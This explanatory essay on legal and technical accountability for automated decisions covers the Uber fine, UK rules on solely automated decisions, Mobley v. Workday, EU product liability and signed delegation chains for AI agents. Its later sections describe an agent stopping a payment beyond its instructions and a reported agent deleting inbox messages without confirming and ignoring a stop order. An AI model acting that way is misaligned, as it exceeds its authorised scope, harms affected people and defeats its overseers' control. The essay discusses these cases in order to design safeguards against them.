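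The authority wrote, "There was no human assessment here", in a statement that Pierluigi Paganini quotes at length in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (2026). *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. After the same complaint, the authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

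Uber disputes some of the facts as well as the size of the fine. Toby Sterling of Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software could flag drivers for suspected fraud if it classified a detour as unnecessary or trips as accepted without the intention of completing them. Uber said that such suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also said that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it is a poor guide to how many people lost income. Drivers may also take detours for innocent reasons, such as a closed road, which a person could have asked about before blocking the account.

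Proving that somebody reviewed the accounts might not be enough for Uber. In an earlier case about dismissed drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company's human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a summary by the EU agency Eurofound. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with that ruling. If Uber now produces evidence of reviewers, the next dispute will be about how much power they had to change decisions.

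Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court had made a final decision as of 8 October 2026. According to PPC Land, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR has been annulled or is under challenge. Uber's fine is about 1.85 per cent of its 2025 turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent. The drivers will not receive the money even if the fine is upheld, but a Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

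### The British alternative and the EU's own proposal

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted on the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026). An organisation may now generally let software make significant decisions alone. It needs a lawful basis for using the data, which cannot be "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes approved in advance as being in the public interest. It must also tell people about the decisions and enable them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions based on sensitive data remain restricted.

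The main difference is who has to act first. Under Article 22, Uber needed an exception before its software could deactivate a driver. Under the British rules, a company with the right safeguards could deactivate the driver and wait for a complaint. The driver would lose income in the meantime, and one who did not know about the right to challenge might never get a human review. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. The British duty to tell people about decisions should help, if organisations comply.

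The British approach also has some merit. An organisation doesn't have to assign a person to review every decision that nobody would dispute, so its reviewers can spend their time on the cases where someone has raised a problem.

Parliament set different rules for the police and other law-enforcement bodies in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. These sections cover only decisions with adverse effects. They also let an authority withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security or to avoid prejudicing an investigation. The authority must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This requirement makes sense because a person who has not been told about a decision cannot ask for a review of it.

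The EU may also relax its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would rewrite Article 22 as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. At present, when an organisation claims that a contract requires automation, a critic can answer that an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would remove this answer by stating that an organisation is not barred from deciding by software alone just because a person could make the decision. Uber could have used such a provision to defend its deactivations as necessary for its contracts with drivers. In August 2026 the change was still a proposal.

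### The test of meaningful human involvement

The British safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, which Article 22A defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement", so somebody must still decide when human involvement is meaningful. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out a test for meaningful involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

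The reviewer has to do this for every decision before the organisation applies it to anyone, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Neither designing the system nor typing in the data counts as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

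The caseworker who approved the tenant's suspension would probably fail the test. If she spent an hour on a batch of 200 suspensions, she had 18 seconds for each one, hardly enough to open the payroll record and compare the date of birth. If a proper check takes five minutes, the batch needs almost 17 hours, or about two working days.

Reviews like hers may be common. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about their recruitment software. Many said the software only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Because the employers volunteered, this sample can't show how common the problem is among employers in general, though volunteers may be more careful than other employers.

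The ICO published its test as a draft on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May, so the final wording may differ. The new legislation also lets ministers specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

The draft's treatment of simple rules is more doubtful. The ICO does not regard software as making a decision if it only applies a rule that a human has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. Robodebt's income averaging was also a simple rule set by people, so a British agency with a similar scheme might argue that its software had not made a decision. The ICO could reasonably reply that averaging involved analysing each person's income, and that its draft treats decisions about benefits as significant. But the guidance would be better if it dealt with this case directly.

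### When the nearest person takes the blame

A rule that a human must approve each decision also ensures there is someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that this person often had little control over what went wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish wrote, the human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

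One of her examples was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged what was happening, and many accounts emphasised their error.

A 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits her argument. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators considered the driver's inattention the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she could have watched the road, but she alone faced criminal punishment for a failure to which her employer had contributed.

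The caseworker with 18 seconds per case had much less of a chance. She did not choose the agent, the batch size or the deadline. Yet her name is on the approval, so the office can tell the tenant that a trained staff member reviewed the suspension. It may also use her approval to argue that the decision was not solely automated.

People who want a human to decide can accept Elish's point if they place the duty only on those with real power to intervene. The ICO's criteria help to judge whether blaming the reviewer is fair. It is fair to blame the caseworker if she had the training, the authority and five minutes, but approved the suspension without opening the record. If she had only 18 seconds, the manager who set that pace is to blame.

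In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defended a broader version of this idea. They argued that a system's actions should be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands its capabilities and their own responsibility for its effects. The ICO, by contrast, does not count designing a system as involvement in a decision. The two positions are compatible, because a designer can deserve blame for a bad system without being able to stop a particular suspension.

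Giving reviewers real power is expensive, because two days of checking for every 200 suspensions could use up much of what the office hoped to save. Managers will therefore be under pressure to shorten the checks again. The office could limit the cost by requiring a human decision only when the outcome would be bad for the tenant, much as the British law-enforcement rules cover only adverse decisions. If the agent went through 10,000 tenancies and proposed 200 suspensions, caseworkers would check those 200 and let the other 9,800 payments continue. They would miss some tenants who were receiving too little, but nobody would lose a subsidy before a person had looked at the file. How much this protects tenants depends on whether reviewers with enough time notice the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested this in experiments.

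## The view that the vendor should answer

The main reason for making the vendor answer is that it can correct faulty payroll matching for every housing office that uses its agent, while a caseworker who notices a wrong match protects one tenant. The vendor also hears about faults from all its customers. If 20 offices each receive two or three complaints from tenants whom the agent has confused with someone of the same name, none of the offices may see a pattern, but the vendor has about 50 complaints about the same fault.

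Another argument is that the vendor can bear the cost more easily than the person harmed. A tenant who loses €600 a month may quickly fall behind with her rent, whereas a vendor can buy insurance and spread the premium across all its customers through a slightly higher price. The California judge Roger Traynor made a similar argument in *Escola v Coca-Cola* (1944), after a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. American courts later made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products partly for this reason.

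The case for making the vendor answer is strongest for faults in the agent itself, because the vendor may not know about problems in an office that uses it, such as a list of tenants that is two years out of date or caseworkers who approve each suspension in 18 seconds.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and that employers rejected every application. He has a degree in finance and experience in IT support and customer service. He once applied at 12.55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour, which suggests that nobody read the application.

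In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. His first complaint called Workday an employment agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because the facts it alleged did not support this or any other basis for liability, but she allowed him to amend it.

His second attempt partly succeeded in July 2024. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true and ask only whether they could support a claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) relies on the wording of three federal anti-discrimination laws, which define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be such an agent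 if an employer has delegated a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting applicants. According to Mobley, Workday's software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and exclude everyone over 40. The maker of the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion and the software took no part in deciding whom to hire.

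At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the design. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, then apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

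She dismissed several other claims. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. He had also not alleged facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate, and knowing about a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. The main claims that survived were for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever anyone intended.

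Suing the vendor made such a claim easier to support. A single rejection is very weak evidence, and Mobley would have had only one against most of the employers. Lin likened his record to more than 100 qualified applicants like him all being rejected by the same company.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other people about the age discrimination claim and invite them to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group as people aged 40 or over who have applied since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The software must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically. This was a preliminary step with a low standard of proof, and Workday can ask Lin to break up the group once there is more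 evidence.

Workday objected that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software during the period. Lin answered that this estimate ignored the limits in the group's definition. The estimate is also based on applications rather than people, and Mobley alone made more than 100. Mealey's reported in *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026) that there were thousands of plaintiffs by April 2026.

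One disputed feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said that customers could switch this feature off or ignore it, and that its AI could not reject anyone unless the employer played some part. Lin replied that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically, so an applicant with a "low" label might still belong to the group.

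The latest major ruling, on 22 June 2026, concerned California's law against employment discrimination. Workday argued that it could be liable under this law only if the employers using its software were liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Lin rejected this argument, relying on a decision of the state's Supreme Court that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own actions. She also allowed applicants from outside California to use the law, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the software from its headquarters in the state. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

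### When is a vendor an agent?

In these rulings, "agent" has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts for a principal. The company Workday is the possible agent, and the employers are the principals. The legal scholar Cheng-chi Chang tests this idea against the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). The three statutes do not define "agent", and the US Supreme Court has held that an undefined legal term in a federal statute normally keeps its common-law meaning.

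Under the Restatement, both sides must agree to the agency relationship. An employer agrees by signing a contract with Workday and uploading its vacancies, and Workday agrees by providing the service. The agent must also act on the principal's behalf, and Workday meets this requirement because it screens applicants for the employer's jobs, not its own.

The agent must also be subject to the principal's control, which is harder to establish. An employer cannot inspect Workday's proprietary rules or supervise thousands of screenings as they happen. Workday could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor, delivering a service in its own way, and that the statutes do not cover it.

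Chang's answer depends on the difference between having a right of control and using it. The Restatement allows someone to be an agent even if the principal has no right to direct their professional judgement, as when a client hires a lawyer. An employer can end its contract with Workday, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual outcomes. It keeps these rights even if it never uses them and the software in practice decides who gets through. Chang calls this "functional control inversion".

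Workday's public defence is that its tools do not make hiring decisions. A spokesperson told HR Dive in June 2026 that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that the technology looks only at job qualifications. This is a good answer to the claim that employers have delegated the decision. But it makes it harder for Workday to argue that it is an independent contractor, because the Restatement requires control by the customer for an agency relationship. If Workday instead argued that customers could not direct its methods, it would look more like the party that decides.

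Chang's answer has a weakness too. Anyone who rents software, including the employer with the spreadsheet, can cancel the contract or stop using a feature, so these rights cannot show that Workday is an agent. The power to reconfigure the screening or override a result is better evidence, because it resembles giving instructions. Chang also goes further than Lin's 2024 order by presenting control inversion as its underlying logic. Lin asked which function the employers had delegated and did not apply the Restatement's test of control, which an appeal court might insist on.

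Products that only recommend candidates are harder to classify. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendation, but not if they weigh it as one consideration among several. As with SCHUFA's credit scores, the vendor's legal position would then depend on how its customers behave. If an employer downloads an open AI model and runs it itself, the model's publisher would not be an agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

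California's regulations of October 2025 removed some of the uncertainty for employers there by defining an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated decision system. The agreement between Lin, the state regulator and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang suggests. Chang argues that it is strong evidence because the three drafted their texts independently, but the regulations and the current complaint both came after Lin's order and use similar language.

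The theory would not automatically help the tenant in the invented case. Mobley can use it because Congress wrote "any agent" into the definition of an employer. The tenant would need a housing law with similar wording, or some other claim against the vendor.

### What the courts have not decided

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone, or whether employers delegate hiring decisions to it. Mobley has shown only that his allegations, if true, could make Workday liable. The employment lawyer Sunshine Fellows describes the case as "far from a final merits decision" in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (2026). Chang expects it to reach summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial, within the next few years.

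The legal basis of the age claim is also unsettled. Two federal appeal courts elsewhere in the country have held that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue for disparate impact, but Lin disagrees. Workday asked to appeal this point immediately, but she refused in July 2026 because an appeal would not bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Workday can raise the point again after a final judgment. No one has settled how Workday and its customers would share the damages if both were liable.

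Mobley also has to obtain the evidence. The argument that the vendor knows its system best assumes that plaintiffs can use this knowledge against the vendor. On 29 May 2026 the magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the data from its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data either, because its contracts say that the customers own it. The plaintiffs may therefore have to ask many employers for the records they need to test Workday's software.

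### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law offers a more direct route to the vendor, but only for some kinds of harm. The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, whether it is part of a device or sold separately. The directive applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

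A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can consider whether the product continues to learn after its release. Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses recommends too high a dose and a patient has to go to hospital. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

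The patient might still be unable to prove a defect in a trained model, so the directive helps her with evidence. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply, if the app obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if it broke safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that she has shown them to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

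Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that courts must be able to order companies to present the evidence in an understandable form, and that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries. A European vendor might therefore find it harder than Workday to keep its test results from a claimant.

The insulin patient can claim for her injury, which may include psychological harm if a doctor certifies it. The directive also covers damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the property or data is used for professional purposes. She can claim for financial losses resulting from any of this damage, such as wages lost during a hospital stay.

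The tenant, by contrast, has lost €600 a month without any injury, damaged property or corrupted data. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and by itself it does not count as damage under the directive. Nor does discrimination, so the directive would not cover a European applicant in Mobley's position either. If the suspension made the tenant ill, she could try to claim for the illness, but she would have to persuade a court that a payroll-matching agent had failed to provide the safety she was entitled to expect. The new rules therefore do little for people who lose benefits or jobs, the typical losses from automated institutional decisions.

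The directive does not stop people from suing a vendor for negligence under national law, but that law often restricts claims for purely financial loss. Germany's general rule on negligence, for example, protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not a person's finances as such.

In September 2022 the European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have helped here. It would have applied to fault-based claims for any type of damage that national law already compensates. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. This would have made existing claims easier to prove, but it would not have created a right to compensation for pure economic loss where national law had none. In February 2025 the Commission announced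 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

EU countries also have to write the Product Liability Directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith, and five countries had made no publicly known progress. National laws will still differ in some respects after the deadline. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may matter a great deal for AI, but Finland will continue to exclude it.

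### What liability does to precautions

To assess the economic argument for vendor liability, suppose the agent wrongly suspends 1,000 tenants' subsidies a year. Each suspension causes €1,800 of harm in late fees, emergency loans and similar costs, not counting the subsidy, which the office has to repay anyway. The vendor could test the agent more thoroughly for €200,000 a year, and the office could check the agent's proposals more carefully for €300,000 a year. Each precaution would halve the number of wrongful suspensions, whether or not the other is taken.

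| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining errors | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 1,000 | €1,800,000 | €1,800,000 |
| Vendor's test only | €200,000 | 500 | €900,000 | €1,100,000 |
| Office's check only | €300,000 | 500 | €900,000 | €1,200,000 |
| Both | €500,000 | 250 | €450,000 | €950,000 |

The total cost is lowest with both precautions. If only the office is liable, it will pay for its own check, which saves €900,000 in compensation. The vendor's test would then cost €200,000 and prevent another 250 errors, saving €450,000, for a net gain of €250,000. But the vendor would pay for the test and the office would get the savings, so the vendor has no financial reason to run it.

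If only the vendor is liable, the problem is reversed. The vendor runs the test, but the office skips a check that would have brought a net gain of €150,000. Dividing the compensation between them by a fixed percentage doesn't work either. The office's €300,000 check pays for itself only if the office bears at least two-thirds of the harm, and the vendor's €200,000 test only if the vendor bears at least four-ninths. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

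If the office alone is liable, a contract can solve the problem. The office can pay the vendor to run the test, and any price between €200,000 and €450,000 leaves both better off. This is harder to arrange when the customers are small. If the same 1,000 errors were spread evenly over 20 offices that all checked carefully, the test would be worth only €22,500 to each. No office would buy it alone, and each would have a reason to wait for the others to pay. The vendor already deals with all 20, which is probably the best economic argument for making it answer for at least part of the harm.

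Liability for fault could also produce both precautions. The vendor would pay if it skipped a test that a careful vendor would have run, and the office would be liable for the rest. The vendor would then run the test to avoid the larger bill, and the office would check because it still faced €900,000 in compensation. This works only if a court can find out what the vendor tested, and the ruling on Workday's bias tests shows that this may be difficult.

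### Indemnities and insurance

Contracts often determine who finally pays. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses, such as compensation the office has paid to a tenant. Chang uses such clauses to answer the objection that liability would cripple software companies. The law would hold the vendor responsible for decisions it effectively makes, and the vendor and its customers could then agree on how to share the cost. Workday already negotiates indemnities with its more than 10,000 customers.

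Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees, which limits how much an indemnity helps. Suppose the office pays €150,000 a year for the agent and the contract caps the indemnity at that amount. With the office's check in place, the remaining harm is €900,000 without the vendor's test and €450,000 with it. The vendor pays €150,000 either way, so the test would save it no money.

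A vendor's promise to run a particular test would do more to prevent errors than a capped promise to pay for them. Fellows advises employers to review what their vendors promise about bias testing, along with indemnities and rights to audit. Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) gives similar advice. A vendor that wants to keep its test results privileged may resist sharing them, and a small office may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

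Insurance spreads the cost more widely and ensures that claims can be paid even if the vendor is small. An insurer can also demand testing before it offers cover, or charge less to vendors that test well. If it cannot tell careful vendors from careless ones, it has to charge them similar premiums, and careful testing then does little to lower a vendor's premium.

Faults in AI systems are also harder to insure than many other accidents. House fires mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict roughly how many claims it will receive in a year. A vendor can fix a fault for all its customers at once, but a faulty update could also reach them all on the same day and produce thousands of claims together. Some insurers are already limiting their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability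 policies from January 2026. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the wider liability under the EU directive.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can also do something that neither the vendor nor the institution wanted. Suppose the office tells the agent only to list possible payroll mismatches, but gives it access to the payment system. The agent finds a mismatch and stops the subsidy itself. The office can point out that it never asked for this, but the vendor can reply that the office gave the agent that access.

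Under a negligence rule, a court would ask what the vendor and the office should each reasonably have done. The vendor could have tested whether the agent stayed within its instructions and built in a block on actions outside them. The office could have given the agent read-only access to the payment records. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

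On the earlier figures, 250 tenants a year still suffer €450,000 of harm after both precautions, although nobody has been careless. Under negligence alone, they bear that loss themselves. Strict liability would make the vendor compensate them without a dispute over how much testing was enough. The vendor would also have to count the remaining harm as a cost when deciding how widely to sell the agent and which tasks to offer it for.

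The main objection is that the vendor does not control how customers use a general-purpose agent. If it had to pay whenever an agent did something unwanted, it would also pay when the cause was a customer's vague instructions or careless grant of access. It might then raise prices for careful customers or refuse to sell to housing offices. Under a negligence rule, a court can consider what each party could have prevented.

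Strict liability for the vendor is easier to defend if it covers only limits the vendor promised. If the vendor promised that the agent could not stop a payment without approval, and the agent stopped one anyway, the vendor should pay however careful it was, because it chose to make the promise and built the mechanism meant to enforce the limit. The office has a weaker case against the vendor if it gave the agent unrestricted access and a vague instruction. To tell these situations apart, a court needs to know what the office had authorised the agent to do, and a dispute over an unwritten instruction may be impossible to settle.

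## The view that authority should be recorded before the agent acts

If nobody writes down what a housing manager told the agent to do, the office and the vendor can each describe the instruction however suits them. Supporters of delegation records want the manager to sign a record of the agent's authority before it starts work, and the payment system to check that record before carrying out any request.

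At present, services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services. If the agent works through a caseworker's account, the payment system's log may therefore show that the caseworker stopped the subsidy at 10.31. Even if she was at lunch, she could not use the log to prove that the agent did it.

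Checking the agent's authority in advance matters at least as much as having evidence of it later. If a payment system finds no permission to stop payments, it can refuse the request, and the tenant keeps her €600. Without that check, a court might work out two years later what the manager told the agent, but by then it can only decide who pays.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably allow all three.

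### Three linked tokens

The payment system needs authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation, which determines whether that actor may do what it asks. An agent can prove its identity and still lack permission to stop a payment.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way to provide both with two existing web standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one online service limited access to their account at another without sharing a password. For example, a traveller can let a calendar service read her airline bookings. She logs in at the airline and approves the access, and the airline gives the calendar service a token, a piece of data that the service presents with each request. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who she is. An OpenID Provider, such as Google, checks her login and issues an ID token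 that other services can verify. An employer can do the same for its staff with its own login system.

The design also relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that someone computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact document. The check fails if even one character has changed.

In the housing office, the manager would first log in and receive her usual ID token. She would then register the agent with the office's OpenID Provider, and the agent would get its own ID token, with a unique identifier and perhaps details of its capabilities and limitations. Finally, she would sign a delegation token containing a hash of each ID token. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data changes, so nobody could attach her permission to a different agent. The delegation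 token would also state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it.

The agent presents the tokens when it contacts the payment system. The payment system checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation token matches the two ID tokens, and compares the request with the permission. It can then identify both the manager and the agent in its log.

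The details about the agent can also prevent mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's AI agent that can only read text. It logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's full access but cannot use a specialist's video assessment, so it recommends a diagnosis from the written notes alone. If its token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

The design may require somebody to authorise the agent separately at each service, and it could let an outside OpenID Provider track which services the agent uses. South and colleagues suggest that verifiable credentials, which a user or agent holds and presents directly, could reduce the tracking, although these credentials have fewer ready-made tools for tasks such as withdrawing permission. Tracking is less of a problem for a housing office with its own login system than for a person whose assistant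 books medical appointments.

### Limits that software can enforce

A signed permission helps only if software can tell which requests it covers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". Her instruction was clear, but no software enforced it, and the agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

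South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as which folders an agent may open. They recommend limits on resources as the main protection because tasks are harder to define precisely, while a database can refuse every attempt to change a record, however the agent interprets its task. The manager could write in plain language that the agent may read payment records but not change them. A language model could translate this into formal access rules, which she would check before signing. She might miss an error in the translation, especially if the rules were long, but a rule this simple would have kept the agent from stopping the subsidy.

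### When one agent passes work to another

An agent may split its work among other agents, some of them from other vendors. The payment system then has to check the whole delegation chain, the series of signed permissions that leads from a person to the agent making the request.

Let A₀ be the manager, and let A₁, A₂ and so on be the agents that receive authority in turn. In link dᵢ, Aᵢ₋₁ gives Aᵢ a set of permitted actions Sᵢ until the expiry time Eᵢ. If the last agent is Aₙ, its request to carry out action a at time t passes only if:

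- Aᵢ₋₁ signed dᵢ, for every link
- hᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁) for every link after the first, where hᵢ is a value stored in dᵢ and H is the hash function, so that nobody can move a link to another chain
- Sᵢ ⊆ Sᵢ₋₁ for every link after the first, so that an agent passes on only actions it may carry out itself
- Eᵢ ≤ Eᵢ₋₁ for every link after the first, so that no permission outlasts the one it came from
- nobody has revoked any link by time t
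- a ∈ Sₙ and t ≤ Eₙ, so that the action is within the last agent's scope and in time

Several designs from 2026 use rules of this kind. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a proposal for US federal agencies, requires every chain to begin with a human user. Under *AGENTCAP* (2026), the checking software works backwards from the last link and never relies on an earlier finding that the chain was valid. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which adds a maximum number of links and a written reason for each delegation.

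Suppose that at 9.00 the manager lets the office's main agent read tenancy files and payroll data, send letters and propose suspensions until 17.00. The main agent lets a correspondence agent read tenancy files and send letters until 12.00. At 10.30 the correspondence agent asks to send the tenant a letter about the payroll mismatch. A minute later it asks the payment system to stop her €600 payment.

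| Check | Send a letter at 10.30 | Stop the payment at 10.31 |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ signed d₁ and A₁ signed d₂ | Pass | Pass |
| h₂ = H(d₁) | Pass | Pass |
| S₂ {read tenancies, send letters} ⊆ S₁ {read tenancies, read payroll, send letters, propose suspensions} | Pass | Pass |
| E₂ (12.00) ≤ E₁ (17.00) | Pass | Pass |
| Nobody has revoked d₁ or d₂ | Pass | Pass |
| a ∈ S₂ | Pass | **Fail** |
| t ≤ E₂ | Pass | Pass |

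The letter goes out and the payment continues. The main agent could not give the correspondence agent permission to stop payments, because S₁ does not include that action either. Only the manager could add it, and her signature would be on the new permission. If the payment stopped anyway, investigators would have three explanations to consider: somebody signed a wider permission, somebody stole a signing key, or the payment system failed to check the permission.

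Some conditions change while an agent is working. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that an OAuth token's contents stay fixed once a server issues it. They treat a delegation more like a contract term that the system re-evaluates at each request. The office could then allow suspensions only while the tenant has no unanswered objection on file.

### Withdrawing authority

Suppose the manager notices at 10.05 that the agent is matching payroll records wrongly. She withdraws its authority immediately, but its token is valid until 11.00. If the payment system checks a current list of withdrawn tokens at every request, the agent can't suspend any more subsidies. If the system checks only the token, an agent that suspends ten subsidies a minute could suspend another 550 before the token expires.

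South calls revocation "largely unsolved" in systems where agents pass on authority without contacting the original issuer. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services share notice of a revocation almost immediately, if they all use it. Prakash's protocol relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token. With a limit of 50 suspensions, the fault could affect at most 50 tenants before somebody had to renew the permission.

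Such limits are harder to enforce when agents share work. If the main agent passes its limit of 50 to two other agents, each holds a valid token for 50, and together they could suspend 100 subsidies. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that two agents can hold the same narrow right when only one of them may use what remains. The rule that scope can only shrink does not prevent this, so other software has to keep a running total.

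### Whether the manager had authority to delegate

The checks described so far do not test the manager's own authority. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose the Authority Protocol, which does. They are executives of ChainIT, which developed the protocol, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

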